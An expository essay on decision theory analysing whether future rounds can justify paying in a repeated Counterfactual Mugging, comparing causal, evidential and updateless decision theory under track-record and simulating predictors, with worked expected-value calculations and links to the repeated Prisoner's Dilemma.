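# Whether later rounds can justify paying in a repeated Counterfactual Mugging

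## The Counterfactual Mugging, its repeated form and the argument to be judged

The Counterfactual Mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of what makes a choice rational. Vladimir Nesov introduced it in *Counterfactual Mugging*, a March 2009 post on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and artificial intelligence. A predictor called Omega tosses a coin. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails, and you must decide whether to pay.

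Decision theorists use the case to tell rival theories apart, since some recommend paying and others refusing. Nesov wrote about a single meeting with Omega. If Omega keeps coming back, whether the choice becomes easy may depend on the rules. The natural argument for paying is that the $100 is then an ordinary investment in later rounds, so even a theory that recommends refusing in the single case should approve of it. Short versions of this argument omit the rules.

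### Nesov's problem

Omega tosses the coin before it appears, so you learn about the deal and your bad luck at the same time. Omega is honest, so the coin was fair and, if it had landed heads, Omega would have paid anyone who pays when asked. Omega decides whether to pay on heads by working out what you would do if asked, which it can do even when it never asks.

Nesov then does a short calculation from the point of view of someone who has not yet seen the coin. If you would refuse, no money changes hands on either side and your expected gain is zero. If you would pay, you lose $100 half the time and receive $10,000 the other half:

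−$100 × 0.5 + $10,000 × 0.5 = $4,950

| | Tails | Heads | Average before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| You pay when asked | −$100 | +$10,000 | +$4,950 |
| You refuse when asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Once you know that the coin fell tails, only the outcomes in the tails column are still possible, and in that column refusing is better by $100. Both calculations are correct, but they start from different states of knowledge. The puzzle is which one you should act on when Omega asks you to pay.

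The clash can arise even if Omega sometimes predicts wrongly. Suppose it predicts correctly with probability r, for payers and refusers alike. Before the toss, paying is worth 5,000r − 50 dollars on average. Refusing is worth 5,000(1 − r) dollars, because Omega gives the $10,000 to a refuser it mistakes for a payer. Paying is worth more whenever r is above 0.505, which is only slightly better than chance.

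If you knew about the deal in advance, you could use a contract to commit yourself to paying. In Nesov's example, you agree with a third party that you will lose $1,000 if Omega asks and you refuse. If the coin then landed tails, you would pay the $100 to avoid losing $1,000. Nesov rules this out by having you learn of the game only after the toss. According to the LessWrong wiki entry on the problem, people generally agree that you should commit beforehand if you can, and disagree only about what to do if you have not.

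One participant in a LessWrong exchange, *Does this particular thought experiment really have any practical application?*, saw no conflict to resolve. They argued that you should buy a lottery ticket before the draw if it is worth more than its price, and that you don't contradict yourself by refusing it at any price once it has lost. Another participant replied that the comparison leaves out the predictor, and that with a predictor, deciding ahead of time is no different from deciding on the spot. The comparison does leave out the predictor, since no lottery pays its winners according to whether they would have bought a losing ticket. But this omission does not show that you should pay, because a person who has seen tails still cannot collect anything on heads.

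Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe a card game that they treat as equivalent, for readers who find Omega hard to take seriously. Alice draws a card that is either high or low, and she may show it. Bob, who reasons well about Alice but cannot see her, then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. She plays only once, and she has drawn a low card. If she shows it, Bob will state p = 0 and she will lose nothing. But if she is someone who shows low cards, Bob can infer that any card she doesn't show is high, so she would lose a full dollar whenever she drew high, for an average loss of 50 cents. If she never shows her card, Bob stays at one half and she loses 25 cents every time. So before the draw she would want to commit to never showing her card, but after drawing low she would rather show it. The 25 cents corresponds to Omega's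 $100, because she gives it up to reduce what she would have lost if she had drawn high.

### What Nesov ruled out

Two of Nesov's stipulations bear directly on repetition. In the post's opening paragraph, Nesov writes that whatever you do, "nothing else will happen differently in reality as a result." A postscript adds that the deal is unique and that you will never see Omega again.

The postscript rules out any gain from later rounds. Without a later meeting, paying cannot get you a better prediction next time, so any reason to pay in the one-off mugging has to come from the toss that has already happened. The postscript also rules out another possible real benefit. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, a coin that depends on a quantum event lands heads in some branches of the universe, and someone might pay for the sake of a counterpart there. Nesov therefore makes the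 coin deterministic, so that it lands tails in practically all branches.

The opening stipulation is broader because it rules out every effect of paying, including effects on your reputation or habits, except the loss of the money. A repeated mugging, in which Omega makes the same kind of offer to the same person over a series of rounds, requires dropping both conditions. If later rounds were added but your payment still changed nothing else, those rounds would be the same whether or not you paid today.

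Readers who meet the problem second-hand can easily miss this. The older LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* keeps the opening stipulation but omits the postscript, and the current LessWrong entry states the problem more briefly and omits both. A reader who starts from the current entry can add a second round without noticing that Nesov had forbidden it.

### Three theories and their verdicts on the one-off case

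Causal and evidential decision theory both rank acts by expected utility. An act's expected utility is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the outcome's probability if you perform the act. The two theories disagree about what "probability if you perform the act" means, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains.

Causal Decision Theory (CDT) recommends the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value, given what you now know. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) summarises this as "Choose the action with the best causal effect." *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes a standard way to make the theory exact. You draw the situation as a graph of causes and effects, cut every arrow leading into your act, set the act to the option you are evaluating,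 and trace its consequences. In the one-off mugging, paying can't change the coin's result, and its only effect is that you lose $100. Paying therefore scores −$100 and refusing scores $0, so CDT recommends refusing.

Evidential Decision Theory (EDT) uses ordinary conditional probabilities instead. It recommends the act that would be the best news, given what you now know, whether or not the act causes the good outcome. EDT and CDT disagree about Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. A clear box holds $1,000, and a closed box holds $1,000,000 if a reliable predictor expected you to take only the closed box, and nothing otherwise. EDT recommends taking only the closed box, because doing so is evidence that the money is there. CDT recommends taking both, because your choice doesn't affect what the closed box holds.

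In the one-off mugging, CDT and EDT both recommend refusing, because both evaluate acts given that the coin fell tails. Your willingness to pay is excellent evidence about what Omega would have predicted on heads, but you already know that the coin fell tails, so paying changes your expected payoff only by the $100 you lose. The LessWrong wiki entry gives the same verdict for EDT, but its reason, that EDT takes every kind of connection into account, explains little and if anything supports paying.

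Updateless Decision Theory (UDT) drops that step. You follow the policy that looked best before you learned anything, including how the coin fell. A policy is a rule for what to do in every situation that could arise. In the one-off mugging, the policy of paying had an expected value of $4,950 and the policy of refusing had an expected value of $0, so UDT recommends paying even after you have seen the coin land tails.

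Wei Dai first set the theory out in August 2009, in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, with the mugging as its first example. Dai writes the problem as a small computer program about an AI that starts with $100. Dai's version swaps heads and tails, but this report keeps Nesov's order. On tails, the AI ends up with nothing if it pays and $100 if it refuses. On heads, it ends up with $10,100 if Omega expects it to pay and $100 otherwise. When the two sides are weighted equally, paying is worth $5,050 and refusing $100, the same $4,950 difference as in Nesov's version. The AI still counts the heads side after seeing tails.

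Soares and Fallenstein argue for choosing policies because doing so can never do worse overall than responding to each observation as it comes, which is itself one of the available policies and not always the best one. This comparison applies before the observations arrive, so a defender of CDT can accept it and still refuse to pay after tails. Demski and Garrabrant raise a more practical difficulty: the theory makes sense only if your earlier self could foresee every situation you might end up in, which no realistic agent can do.

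LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* describes both CDT and EDT as dynamically inconsistent about the mugging, because they recommend refusing when Omega asks but would recommend agreeing to pay if the question came early enough. Suppose Omega predicts by scanning you in detail and running the scan. Before the scan, CDT recommends committing to pay, since the commitment will affect what Omega finds. After the scan, it recommends refusing, even if nobody has yet seen the coin, because nothing you do now can alter the copy. EDT recommends committing until you learn how the coin fell. These verdicts assume that you give no credence to being the copy yourself. If you think you might be inside Omega's prediction, your answer may earn the $10,000, and CDT and EDT can then recommend paying too.

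### The argument from later rounds

The argument to be judged comes from the LessWrong wiki entry, in a remark about Timeless Decision Theory, a relative of UDT devised by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. The entry credits Yudkowsky with the view that you should pay if the mugging recurs, "on the basis of enhancing its probability of gaining $10000 in the next round." It adds, "This seems to be Causal Decision Theory prescription as well."

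The older LessWrong Wiki has the same two sentences. Neither version explains how the rounds work, how paying raises the probability, or why the claim is hedged with "seems". A commenter on Nesov's post put the thought more bluntly, comparing payment in a game of many rounds to buying a financial instrument that goes up in value.

The argument combines three claims, and some could be true without the others. One is that paying is advantageous. This is hard to dispute as a claim about policies. Before the first toss, a person whose rule is to pay can expect $4,950 a round, or $49,500 over ten rounds, while a person whose rule is to refuse can expect nothing. But the argument is addressed to someone who has just seen tails and is deciding whether to pay this particular $100. For that person, the claim has to be that paying now makes the later rounds go better than refusing now would. A small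 improvement would be enough, since $100 is one per cent of $10,000. A payment that raised the chance of a single later prize by more than one percentage point would cover its own cost, provided it brought no further costs. It is much less clear whether paying raises that chance at all.

The claim that CDT recommends paying needs more support, because paying now must cause the later gain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a simple example of evidence without causation. If you toss a coin whose bias you do not know and it lands heads, that is evidence that the next toss will land heads too, but it does not cause the next toss to do so. Payments to Omega might work in the same way. People who pay today may tend to be people who would pay tomorrow, and Omega may tend to reward them tomorrow, without today's $100 contributing to the reward. Unlike EDT, CDT cannot count such a correlation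 in favour of paying, so a correlation between paying now and winning later would not be enough to establish the wiki's second sentence.

The wiki also suggests that the result bears on Nesov's original puzzle, by bringing up the recurring case while going through answers to the one-off case. That suggestion would need an argument. Nesov deliberately removed the later rounds, and UDT recommends paying without them because of what would have happened if the coin had landed heads. It is an open question whether someone who pays the same $100 as an investment in the next round has learned anything about UDT's reasons for paying.

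### Questions to settle, in order

The wiki's two sentences do not fix the rules of the repeated game, and the verdict may change with them. These are the points to settle, roughly in the order in which they can sink the argument:

1. Does Omega toss a fresh coin each round? A later $10,000 needs a later heads, and a single toss reused for every round may never supply one.
2. What does Omega predict from? A track-record predictor goes by what you did in earlier rounds, while a simulating predictor works out what you would do in the very round at hand, so today's payment may matter to one and not to the other.
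3. Is there a known last round? An investment needs a future to pay off in, and if everyone knows when the game ends, the lack of a future in the last round may undermine the rounds before it.
4. Can today's payment change a later choice or a later prediction? CDT credits the payment only with what it causes, so a gain that merely tends to accompany paying does not count.
5. Could you have the later gain while refusing today? If you could keep your $100 now and still become someone who pays from the next round on, the later rounds would give you no reason to pay in this one, however much they were worth.

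## When Omega predicts from your past behaviour

The argument from later rounds is strongest when Omega knows you only by your record. Suppose Omega tosses a fresh coin in every round. On tails, it asks you for $100 and notes whether you pay. On heads, it uses its notes to predict whether you would have paid on tails, and gives you $10,000 if it predicts that you would have. This is the track-record predictor, and you know how it works.

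Suppose the coin lands tails and you pay the $100. Your payment goes into the record, and in a later round Omega reads the record and predicts that you would pay. If that round's coin lands heads, you receive $10,000. Because paying now helps cause that later prize, the prize can count in favour of paying under CDT.

With this Omega, paying the $100 today itself contributes to later winnings, rather than only showing that you are the kind of person who wins. Character affects the later predictions only through what a person does when Omega asks. A miser who pays once by mistake gets the same credit as a lifelong payer, and Omega records a refusal if a lifelong payer has left their wallet at home.

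It also matters that each round uses a fresh coin. After tails today, the next toss still has a one-half chance of heads, so a favourable prediction could earn something.

### One later round

Take the shortest case, in which you know that exactly one more round will follow and that Omega will go by what you do today. Paying costs you $100 and buys a half chance of $10,000:

−$100 + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,900

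This assumes that you would refuse if the last coin landed tails, as CDT recommends when no round remains to benefit from a payment. If you would pay then as well, you also face a half chance of losing another $100:

−$100 + 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,850

Both figures are gains over never paying, which has an expected value of $0. The missing $50 is the expected cost of the later payment, and it does not count against today's. Suppose you would pay in the last round whatever you did now. Refusing today would then leave you with an expected loss of $50, and paying today would still improve your prospects by $4,900.

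Omega may give a single payment less weight than that. Let q be the increase in the probability of a favourable prediction in the last round if you pay today instead of refusing. Since the coin must also land heads for you to win the prize, paying adds 0.5 × $10,000 × q, or $5,000q, to your expected winnings. This covers the $100 payment when q is at least two percentage points.

The same q can also represent how likely you think it is that Omega uses the record at all. Suppose q is 5%, and that otherwise your payment affects nothing later. The payment is then worth $250 on average, so CDT still recommends it even though you think Omega probably doesn't use the record.

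A long record can move q in the other direction. Suppose Omega makes a favourable prediction with a probability equal to the share of its requests that you have met. If today's request is the tenth, paying raises that share by a tenth compared with refusing, which is worth $500 in a single later round. On the fiftieth request, paying only breaks even. On the hundredth, the increase is worth $50, and CDT recommends refusing if one round remains. A person with a long history of paying can therefore have less reason to pay than a newcomer. More later rounds would reduce this effect, since today's payment counts in each of them. With nine more rounds certain to follow, the break-even point moves to about the 450th request.

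### A series with no fixed end

Having just one extra round is artificial, and a known end causes its own problems. It is more natural to assume that each round is followed by another with a fixed probability d. Suppose also that after you refuse once, Omega never again predicts that you would pay.

A person in good standing who keeps paying can expect $4,950 from each later round, the figure Nesov calculated for a single toss. The next round takes place with probability d, the one after it with probability d², and so on, so the expected number of later rounds is d + d² + d³ + …, which adds up to d/(1 − d). Refusing today saves $100 and forfeits all of this. CDT therefore recommends paying when

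100 ≤ 4,950d/(1 − d)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − d and collecting terms gives 100 ≤ 5,050d, so paying is worthwhile if d, the chance of meeting Omega again, is at least about 0.0198, or just under 2%.

The calculation assumes that you will go on paying. This is consistent with CDT's own advice, because the series looks the same from every round, so a reason to pay today will be just as good next time. The threshold value of d is the same even if you expect to refuse the next time Omega asks. Today's payment still preserves your claim to any prizes that come before then, and at the threshold the next payment would just cover its own cost, so it makes no difference whether you expect to make it.

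Game theorists use the same device for the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) calls the continuation probability "the shadow of the future" and notes that discounting later payoffs has much the same mathematical effect. If you value next round's money at 80% of today's and think there is an even chance of a next round, you can set d to 0.4 and leave the rest of the calculation unchanged.

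The unforgiving Omega also follows a strategy known from the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The strategy, now called GRIM, cooperates until the other player defects and then defects for good. Omega cooperates by making a favourable prediction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Nash described GRIM around 1950, when he commented on an experiment in which two people played the Prisoner's Dilemma a hundred times. He observed that GRIM is an equilibrium strategy when the game has no fixed end. In an equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

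### If Omega forgives

Paying may be worthwhile only because permanent exclusion is such a harsh penalty for withholding $100 once. To test this, suppose Omega goes only by your most recent answer, so that a refusal loses you the prizes only until you next pay. This Omega in effect plays Tit for Tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. Tit for Tat won both of Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and he thought its forgiveness was one of the reasons.

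Let L be the prize money you can expect to lose by refusing today, if you will pay the next time Omega asks. With probability d there is another round. If its coin lands heads, you miss $10,000 and are still in bad standing, so you face the loss L again. If it lands tails, you pay and the loss stops. That gives

L = d × 0.5 × (10,000 + L)

and so L = 5,000d/(1 − 0.5d). The table compares this with the unforgiving case.

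| Continuation probability d | Expected number of later rounds | Future value lost if Omega never forgives | Future value lost if the next payment restores your standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.02 | $101 | $101 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | $550 | $526 |
| 0.5 | 1 | $4,950 | $3,333 |
| 0.9 | 9 | $44,550 | $8,182 |
| 0.99 | 99 | $490,050 | $9,802 |

At d = 0.9, forgiveness cuts the loss for refusing once from about $44,550 to about $8,180, which is still far more than the $100 you save by refusing. However long the series, one refusal costs you at most $10,000 on average with the forgiving Omega, because on average only one heads comes up before the next tails. Forgiveness doesn't change the threshold for paying, which is 0.0198 in both columns.

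### The last round, where this Omega goes wrong

Suppose the series has a known length of ten rounds, and the player follows CDT and has paid at least once. In each of the first nine rounds, the player pays whenever Omega asks, because paying can influence a later prediction. The tenth round has no later prediction to influence, so the player would refuse. Omega has recorded only payments, so it predicts another. If the last coin lands heads, Omega gives $10,000 to someone who would not have paid on tails. If it lands tails, Omega asks for $100 and the player refuses. The prediction is wrong either way, and anyone who understood why the player had been paying could have predicted the mistake.

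The $4,900 gain from one later round depends on this mistake. Half the time, the player collects a reward meant for people who would pay in that round, even though the player intends to refuse. An Omega that correctly predicted the last round would give this player nothing.

Nesov's Omega works out what you would do if it asked, so it would still predict correctly in the last round. A simple tally of correct predictions might not distinguish it from an Omega that relies on your track record. If the track-record Omega errs only in the last round, it is 90% accurate over ten rounds and 99% accurate over a hundred, far above the 50.5% at which a policy of paying starts to have the higher expected value in Nesov's puzzle. With a constant continuation probability, the tally can't distinguish them at all, since a CDT player then pays every time and the track-record Omega is always right. The two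 kinds of Omega differ in what they would predict about someone who is about to depart from their record, and an average over ordinary rounds includes few or no such cases.

The mistake doesn't affect the earlier rounds. In the ninth round the player knows that they will refuse in the tenth, but paying still leads to a favourable prediction, because Omega relies on past choices and doesn't reason about how the series will end. A known end therefore costs this Omega one payment at most. If Omega simulated each later choice instead, the earlier rounds would be open to backward induction, in which doubts about paying in the last round weaken the reason to pay in the round before it, and so on back to the first. The finite Prisoner's Dilemma is a partial parallel. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a 1982 result by David Kreps and colleagues that if rational players think there is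 some chance that the other is playing Tit for Tat, there are equilibria in which both defect only near the end. A player facing a track-record Omega doesn't have to rely on such a chance, because they know the rule Omega follows.

### Is it still a Counterfactual Mugging?

The payoffs are the same as Nesov's, and on tails you still pay when you can no longer win the prize in that round. But the reasoning no longer involves a counterfactual. In the one-off mugging, the $10,000 depends on what you would have done if the same coin had landed the other way. Here it depends on what you did in an earlier round, and you pay now because of what you will receive in a later one.

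Writers on Newcomb's problem, the choice between taking a closed box alone and taking both boxes, have faced a similar question. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal 2026) lists the conditions a case must meet to count as Newcomb's problem. One condition, which Neal calls uncontroversial, is that the participants have no motive to influence what anyone predicts about them in a future episode, which probably means that nobody takes part twice. Neal notes that J. L. Mackie considered repeated play in the 1970s and thought it contrary to the spirit of the problem. If we hold the mugging to the same standard, the track-record version is a different problem.

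Another of Neal's conditions is that nothing you know while deliberating should change your estimate of how likely the predictor is to be right about each of your options. Neal applies this to a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger in which a predictor asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She is, and she knows that such students nearly always take both boxes, so she can infer before choosing that the closed box is empty. You are in much the same position with a track-record Omega. If you remember your own answers and know the rule, you can work out what Omega predicts you will do this round, and that prediction stays the same whether you pay or refuse.

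A predictor can use your past behaviour without making the problem one about reputation. The realistic predictors that Neal describes use information about a person's history and compare the person with others who have already chosen, but someone who meets such a predictor only once has no reputation to protect. Reputation matters in the repeated mugging because today's choice becomes part of the history that the same predictor will consult when you meet it again.

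The result resembles the tendency, mentioned in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, for customers to tip better in local restaurants than in distant ones. A good tip at a local restaurant may be a sound investment in future service, but that is little evidence that the customer has any reason to tip in a town they will never visit again. The track-record mugging seems to be "ordinary reputation-building", and CDT has no difficulty with it.

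Reputation with an Omega that reads only its notes on past behaviour is simpler than reputation among people, who can be fooled by promises and appearances. Mackie (1977), in *Newcomb's Paradox and the Direction of Causation*, suggested that the ideal player of a repeated Newcomb game would appear reformed at the start of every round and then take both boxes again. That trick would fail against this Omega, because the player could look reformed only by paying.

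### Schmidt-Petri on repeated Newcomb problems

Schmidt-Petri (2004), in *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners Dilemmas*, comes closest to a worked-out academic defence of the argument from later rounds, though for Newcomb's problem and not for the mugging. The paper starts from the philosopher David Lewis's claim, in *Prisoners Dilemma*, that the Prisoner's Dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side. Each prisoner can take a visible $1,000 or leave it, and each receives $1,000,000 if the other leaves theirs. In Newcomb's problem, taking only the closed box corresponds to cooperating, and taking both boxes to defecting.

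Schmidt-Petri then applies results from game theory. In a single Prisoner's Dilemma you should defect, so in a single Newcomb problem you should take both boxes. If the game repeats an indefinite number of times, you should cooperate, so you should take one box. On this view, causal decision theorists are right only about the single case, and their opponents are right when the problem repeats. Nozick's original description doesn't make clear which case he meant, and Schmidt-Petri says this ambiguity is why both answers seem plausible.

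The conclusion about repetition holds if the predictor predicts from your past choices. Suppose it fills the closed box until you take both boxes, then leaves it empty in every later round. Taking both today gains you $1,000 but costs you $999,000 in each later round, so taking one box is worthwhile whenever d is at least 0.001. The reasoning is the same as in the mugging, but the threshold is lower because the prize is larger relative to the sacrifice.

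But the conclusion doesn't hold for indefinite repetition in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a "folk theorem" that the indefinitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma has equilibria with every level of mutual cooperation, including none. If both players always defect, for example, neither can gain by cooperating alone. Similarly, if a Newcomb predictor left the closed box empty in every round regardless of what you did, you should take both boxes every time. Repetition makes cooperation worthwhile only when the other side's later behaviour depends on yours, as Omega's does in the mugging because of the rule we gave it.

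Schmidt-Petri explains the response by the symmetry of the game. If both players want to maximise their payoffs, the symmetry leads them to act alike, so the prediction can be expected to match the choice without a supernatural predictor. This explanation requires the predictor to be a player with its own payoffs, like those in a Prisoner's Dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hurley and Bermúdez also dispute the analogy, arguing that the two puzzles differ significantly.

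The mugging fits the model even less well. Before the toss, your expected payoffs are in the order a Prisoner's Dilemma requires. You expect $4,950 if Omega is willing to give the prize and you are willing to pay, $5,000 if Omega gives and you refuse, and a loss of $50 if you pay and Omega withholds. But if Omega cares about money as you do, mutual cooperation costs it $4,950 a round on average, and it would be better off if both sides refused. Both players in a Prisoner's Dilemma must prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, and Omega would do so only if your $100 were worth more than $10,000 to it. We therefore have to stipulate that Omega rewards payers, because self-interest doesn't explain it.

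In a single Newcomb problem, taking only the closed box can look attractive because it may still hold the money. In the mugging, you have already seen tails, so the present round can only cost you $100. Schmidt-Petri's verdict on the single Newcomb problem carries over, since it matches CDT's advice to refuse, but the mugging lacks the most obvious source of the temptation that the verdict was meant to explain, which is the chance of getting the money in the present round.

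In the repeated case, the difference affects how much of the return comes later. Someone in good standing who takes one box gives up $1,000 and collects $1,000,000 in the same round. Someone who pays Omega collects nothing in that round and may never collect anything afterwards. With an unforgiving Omega and a continuation probability of 0.1, someone who has just paid and will always pay has roughly a 5% chance of ever receiving another prize. CDT still recommends paying, because the later rounds are worth $550 on average, but about 95% of such payers will end up at least $100 poorer.

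## When Omega simulates each later choice

Now suppose that Omega is a simulating predictor and keeps no record. The rounds are otherwise the same, but on heads Omega simulates you as you are at that point, with all your memories of earlier rounds, to work out whether you would have paid in that round if asked. It gives you $10,000 if the simulated you pays.

A payment can now affect a later prediction only by changing what you would do in that later round, perhaps through memory, habit, or a resolve that grows firmer when you act on it. Someone who pays by mistake in the first round but would refuse in the second gets nothing if the second coin lands heads. Someone who has refused nine times still gets the prize if the tenth coin lands heads and they would have paid on tails.

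### Influencing your own future behaviour

The LessWrong user underling relied on this kind of influence in a 2010 exchange about Newcomb's problem (*All of underling's Comments + Replies*). Underling defended taking both boxes in a single game but accepted that you should take one box if the game repeats or if you hear about it beforehand. In those cases, underling wrote, you can "causally influence your future behaviour", and therefore the prediction. In the single game, the prediction has already happened, and only backwards causation could change it.

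Another user, thomblake, asked why the same influence isn't available in the single game, since people who have heard of Newcomb's problem can decide how they would act before any Omega appears. Everyone in the discussion had heard of it, so thomblake thought underling had conceded the whole argument.

Nesov's mugging rules out thomblake's reply because you learn of the deal only after the toss. The repeated mugging doesn't rule out underling's point, since from the second round onwards you know the deal before the toss. But underling says only that you *can* influence your later behaviour. Whether CDT recommends paying also depends on how much difference this particular payment makes.

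Timing also matters, because today's payment can only influence predictions that Omega has not yet made. If Omega ran the simulations for all rounds before the first round began and stored the answers, paying today would come too late to improve any prediction. If it made you more likely to pay in future, it would only increase your expected loss. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) makes a similar point about Newcomb's problem. If the predictor bases its prediction on your DNA at birth, CDT recommends taking both boxes even when you consider the choice years in advance. The rest of this section therefore assumes that Omega examines you again in each round.

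### How large the effect must be

Suppose exactly one more round is certain to follow, and let x be the amount by which paying today raises the probability that you would pay in it. Someone who would pay can expect $4,950 from that round, and someone who would refuse can expect nothing. Paying today is therefore worth

−$100 + $4,950x

This is positive when x is more than about 2.02 percentage points. If paying today raised the chance that you would pay next time from 30% to 40%, it would earn you $495 on average, or $395 after subtracting the $100 you paid. If paying today doesn't affect your later choice, x is zero and you lose $100.

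The threshold is slightly higher than the two percentage points needed when Omega predicts from your track record. In that case, you could improve your chance of the prize and still intend to refuse in the last round. When Omega simulates each later choice, you can improve your chance only by becoming more likely to pay, which also raises the expected cost of a later payment.

The threshold rises further if Omega sometimes errs. If it predicts correctly with probability r, being a payer in the later round is worth 10,000r − 5,050 dollars more than being a refuser. At 90% accuracy the difference is $3,950, so x has to reach about 2.5 points.

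The more rounds follow, the smaller the effect today's payment needs to have on each one to justify paying, because the effects add up. If ten more rounds are certain and the effect is the same on each, 0.2 points per round is enough. If the effect halves with every round of a long series, it needs to start at about one point.

Paying could also have the opposite effect, because someone who pays and gets nothing in return may feel cheated and resolve never to pay again. In that case x is negative, and paying loses money both now and in later rounds.

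The argument is about what CDT recommends, so it can't rely on habit, even though many people could probably believe that paying once would make them two percentage points more likely to pay again. A person who always follows CDT will follow it in the later round too. If the coin lands tails then, they will consider what paying would cause from that point on, and having paid before gives them no reason to pay again.

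### Three rounds, solved from the end

Suppose you know there are three rounds. You follow CDT and know that you will keep following it. You can then work out your choices by backward induction, starting with the last round.

Round three is the last, so if the coin lands tails, paying costs you $100 and can't affect a later round. You therefore refuse, whether or not you paid before. This means that if the coin lands heads in round three, Omega's simulation of you refuses and you receive nothing.

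Paying after tails in round two could earn you money only by making you willing to pay in round three. But you will refuse in round three whatever you do now, so you refuse in round two as well.

In round one, both later choices are already settled in the same way. Paying would change neither of them, and you refuse again.

You finish with what you started with, whereas someone who would pay in all three rounds could expect to gain $14,850. Adding rounds does not help, since the same backward reasoning applies to three hundred rounds.

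This reasoning treats your later choices as facts that you can predict but can't control now. Wolfgang Schwarz (2021) defends this treatment in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* against Arif Ahmed's objection that CDT can lead you through a series of choices when you know in advance that a different series would leave you better off. In Ahmed's example, you face a Newcomb problem and then bet on whether the predictor predicted your choice correctly. Schwarz answers that you control only the choice in front of you and should treat your future acts like those of another agent. You can't bring about the better series now, just as one player in a Prisoner's Dilemma can't bring about mutual cooperation alone.

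Schwarz distinguishes between a plan you could rationally adopt in advance, if you were sure to follow it, and a plan you could rationally carry out at each step. In the three-round mugging, paying whenever Omega asks is a plan of the first kind but not the second. If Schwarz is right, this mismatch is not an objection to CDT. But the defence does not help anyone who wants CDT to recommend paying, because it relies on the claim that you cannot now directly control the later choices that would make paying worthwhile.

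The induction depends on your being certain what you will do in the last round. If paying in round two would make you more than 2.02 percentage points likelier to pay in round three, for instance out of habit, CDT would recommend paying in round two. You would then be relying on yourself to follow CDT imperfectly in round three.

### Two stable patterns when the series has no known end

If each round is followed by another with probability d, you can't reason backward from a known last round. What you should do today depends on how your later selves would respond to each answer, and more than one set of expectations about their responses can be self-consistent.

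One stable pattern is to always refuse. If every later self will refuse no matter what you do now, paying costs $100 and gains you nothing, so you should refuse too. Each later self can reason the same way. This holds for every value of d, even if the game is almost certain to continue for thousands of rounds.

Another rule is "pay as long as I have never refused". Suppose you have never refused and your later selves will follow this rule. If you pay today, the next self would pay too, but if you refuse, every later self will refuse. Omega's simulations will predict this in either case. The payoffs are the same as with the unforgiving track-record predictor, so paying is better whenever d is at least about 0.0198.

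But now you lose the prizes only because you keep refusing in later rounds. The simulating predictor has no rule about past refusals, and would reward you again as soon as you became willing to pay.

Under either pattern, no single self has a reason to depart from it if the others follow it. This holds even for the refusals that serve as a threat in the second pattern, because once you have refused, the second pattern becomes the first. CDT recommends paying if you expect your later selves to follow the second pattern and refusing if you expect them to follow the first, and the rules of the game don't determine which to expect. The second pattern also requires memory, because a player who forgets each round as it ends cannot make a later choice depend on an earlier one.

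### The fresh-start objection

The second pattern has a weakness. It requires that if you refuse today, you also refuse every time Omega asks later. But your later self will face the same coin, the same prize and the same chance of further rounds as you do now. If the prospect of further rounds makes paying worthwhile for you now, it should be just as worthwhile for your later self to ignore the earlier refusal and start paying.

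At d = 0.9, the later rounds are worth $44,550 to someone who would pay in all of them. The later self can refuse forever and get nothing, or pay $100 and start a new run of payments, for a net gain of $44,450 if the selves after it also pay. It therefore has good reason to start again, and there is no other player who could stop it.

If you can foresee today that your next self will pay whatever you do now, Omega will predict that too, so refusing today costs you nothing. You would keep your $100 and leave the paying to your later selves. But each of them can reason the same way about the selves that follow, so the paying can stop even though the series has no last round.

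The penalty can be milder than permanent refusal. For example, the rule could be "pay, but after an improper refusal, refuse for one round and then resume paying". If you break this rule today, Omega will find in the next round that you would refuse, and you will miss a round worth $4,950. The expected loss is 4,950d dollars, which exceeds $100 when d is above about 0.0202.

| What your later selves do if you refuse today | Expected loss at d = 0.5 | Expected loss at d = 0.9 | What a later self would prefer when Omega asks during the penalty |
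|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse for ever | $4,950 | $44,550 | To start paying again |
| Refuse for one round, then resume | $2,475 | $4,455 | To carry out the penalty and keep $100 |
| Resume at once | $0 | $0 | There is no penalty |

The objection in its original form does not apply to the one-round penalty. If Omega asks during the penalty round, your later self is glad to refuse, because refusing saves $100 and you resume paying afterwards either way. The penalty is a loss for your present self, who wants a chance at the prize in the next round.

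But the rule now requires your later selves to accept a refusal in the penalty round and treat any other refusal as a breach. If you could persuade them that today's refusal was permitted, you would keep the $100 and lose nothing, and each of them would like to make the same excuse. The rule works only if you expect your later selves to distinguish strictly between the two kinds of refusal, even though the difference doesn't affect what they can win.

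### Personal rules and why a lapse might matter

Psychologists and economists have studied similar bargains between a person's successive selves. In *Recursive Self-Prediction*, the psychiatrist George Ainslie proposes that people come to treat repeated, similar choices as moves in something like an iterated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each choice then becomes a test case for whether cooperation will continue, which gives the person an extra motive that they experience as willpower. Ainslie and Monterosso likewise trace the will to a relationship like a Prisoner's Dilemma among successive motivational states.

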